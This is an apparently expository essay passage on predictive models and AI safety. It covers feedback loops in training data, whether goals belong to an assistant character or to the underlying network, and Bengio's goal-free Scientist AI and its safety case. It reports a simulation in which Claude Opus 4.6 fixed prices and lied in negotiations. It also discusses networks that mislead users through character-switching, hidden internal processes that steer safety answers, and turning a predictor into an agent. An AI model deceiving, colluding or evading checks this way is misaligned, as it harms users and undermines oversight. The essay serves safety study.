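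*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) also discusses a risk that comes from accurate simulation. A user who wants research help might ask a predictive model to continue a paper dated ten years in the future. If the model predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, it will forecast what such a system would write, and that system may have harmful goals. This is the prediction orthogonality thesis applied to an agent more capable than any human author.

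### Predictors in a loop with the world

According to active inference, a theory mainly about brains, an organism reduces its prediction errors both by revising its picture of the world and by acting to make the world fit that picture. A single round of pretraining involves only revision. But the outputs of deployed models end up on the web, where developers get training data for later models.

For instance, a model might find an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in blogs and papers, some of which end up in the next model's training text. Training then strengthens whatever computation produces that explanation. On this view, a predictor whose outputs affect the world comes to resemble an active inference system, because training favours computations that have already made the world's text more like their own output. As with the bank forecasts,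 this happens through selection and requires no intention.

The loop is slow as long as developers train new models only from time to time. It would tighten if models learned continuously or had constant access to the web. Part of it already exists, since much of the K2 Team's pretraining text was synthetic. How strongly the loop shapes new models is much less clear, because a model's output is mixed with everything else in the corpus and developers filter what they use. More speculatively, proponents also expect tighter loops to make models more aware of themselves. They argue that a system can better predict the effects of its own actions if it represents itself as their cause.

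### Whose goals an assistant pursues

Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The goal behind such behaviour could belong to the Assistant character, to the network that produces the character, or to neither. They call this the question of the "locus of agency". It matters to developers because making the character trustworthy solves most of the problem only if the character's goals drive the model's behaviour.

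Some people think all the agency belongs to the character. They compare the network to an operating system, which runs programs without having aims of its own. One piece of evidence comes from post-trained models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued the line as part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, and showed no sign of a goal carried over from its chats. Another argument is that pretraining already teaches a network to simulate many goal-directed people, so adapting one of them is an easier way to fit the later training than building a new agent. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses.

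The opposing picture is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. The chess and Go programs show that reinforcement learning can create agency that doesn't come from human characters. Post-training also changes what models write outside the Assistant's lines. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's message in the coin-flip test, it made the Assistant's preferred outcome far more likely. When it had to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

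A defender of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the preferences in both tests match the Assistant's. A preference that conflicted with the Assistant's and persisted across characters would be much stronger evidence that the network has separate goals.

The goal may also not belong to anything with a human-like psychology. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a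 whole still misleads the user. A simple rule for switching between characters could also serve a goal such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters had that goal.

Whether a model has agency outside the character it simulates may depend on how much post-training teaches it. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study, small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles. Researchers comparing models before and after post-training have found few new internal features, under 1% in one case, but those few could still matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for such agency.

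### A predictor designed to have no goals

Bengio's group wants to avoid this uncertainty by building a predictor with no goals. Its design, Scientist AI, is based on the idea that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the means to act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as limiting the goals and the means to act while increasing the intelligence.

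The group defines a goal as a system's preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A weather forecaster who minimises ordinary log loss has no such preference. If her loss is doubled on rainy days, she acquires one, and her best forecast for a day with a 50% chance of rain becomes 67%.

Scientist AI treats an ordinary written claim as it would treat Aristotle's claim about the Sun. It records that somebody made the claim and leaves open whether it is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible reasons for the statement. These must include "the product is safe", but the Explainer can add others, such as that the company wants to sell the product.

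Bayes' rule then determines how much the statement counts. Say that 70% of such products are safe, and that companies call their products safe 99% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. The statement raises the probability of safety only from 70% to 72%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass raises it from 70% to 96%. (These numbers are invented.)

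The training procedure must also be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant. It uses a fixed dataset, and no one may reward the predictor or choose between versions based on what happens after deployment. This rules out the year-long trial that favoured the 95% forecast. The developers can still record the results of published forecasts as observations in a later dataset, so forecasts can affect later training through their effects on the world, but the developers never use those results to score the predictor.

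The predictor still has to handle questions about its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat an announcement as an action and require that an announced forecast q satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

where Q is the predictor's probability that y is true given x, and "do" means that somebody makes the announcement, whatever else is the case. For the bank, both 0.50 and 0.95 pass. Separate code, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one. If no value passes, as with the epidemic, the scaffold can pick the forecast that comes closest. With the numbers above, that is 50%, which would still be 40 percentage points too high. So somebody's preference does decide which forecast comes true, but it is in readable code instead of the network's weights.

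### What the safety case shows

The 2025 proposal included a short-term step, in which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to judge whether another system's proposed actions are harmful. The long-term plan was to train the predictor from scratch, without starting from a model that imitates people. The main result since then is mathematical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

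probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Here, a predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause serious harm even with a safety check on its outputs. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, among predictors with the same training loss, whatever that loss is. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

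The claim that C and R are small rests on argument rather than measurement. C should be small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful effects. R should be small because a harmful plan would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. Twenty independent misjudgements, each with a one-in-ten chance, would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But misjudgements can share a cause. A single false belief that some chemical is harmless could lead the predictor to approve every step of a plan that uses it, so the misjudgements might occur together far more often. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or mistakes caused by missing data.

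An honest predictor can also become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with some goal would do and have a program carry out the answers. The proposed defence is to have the predictor estimate the harm from each answer and block any answer whose estimated harm is above a threshold. This works only if the user cannot remove the check.

Another objection is that a network may represent facts that never appear in its answers. The problem of getting a model to report what it represents is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie, so people can trust its confident answers. The later paper is more cautious, conceding that the network might have beliefs it can't put into words, and that a goal-directed process inside it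 could in principle produce sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It replies that such steering would raise the training loss and would rarely arise by accident. This reply again relies on R and C being small.

The design also relies on truth being a good way to compress the evidence. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favour "the product is safe" as an explanation because one fact can account for many statements, measurements and contradictions. Krestnikov's experiments give some reason for doubt, since his models generally didn't favour correct algebra over a consistent false rule. But his models had no direct observations to check the rule against, whereas Scientist AI would have some, such as laboratory measurements and proofs. The risk is therefore greatest on subjects with many statements and few measurements. Bengio and colleagues say that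 the predictor should be uncertain or decline to answer in such cases. An experiment could test this by giving it a popular falsehood and varying the number of measurements that contradict it.
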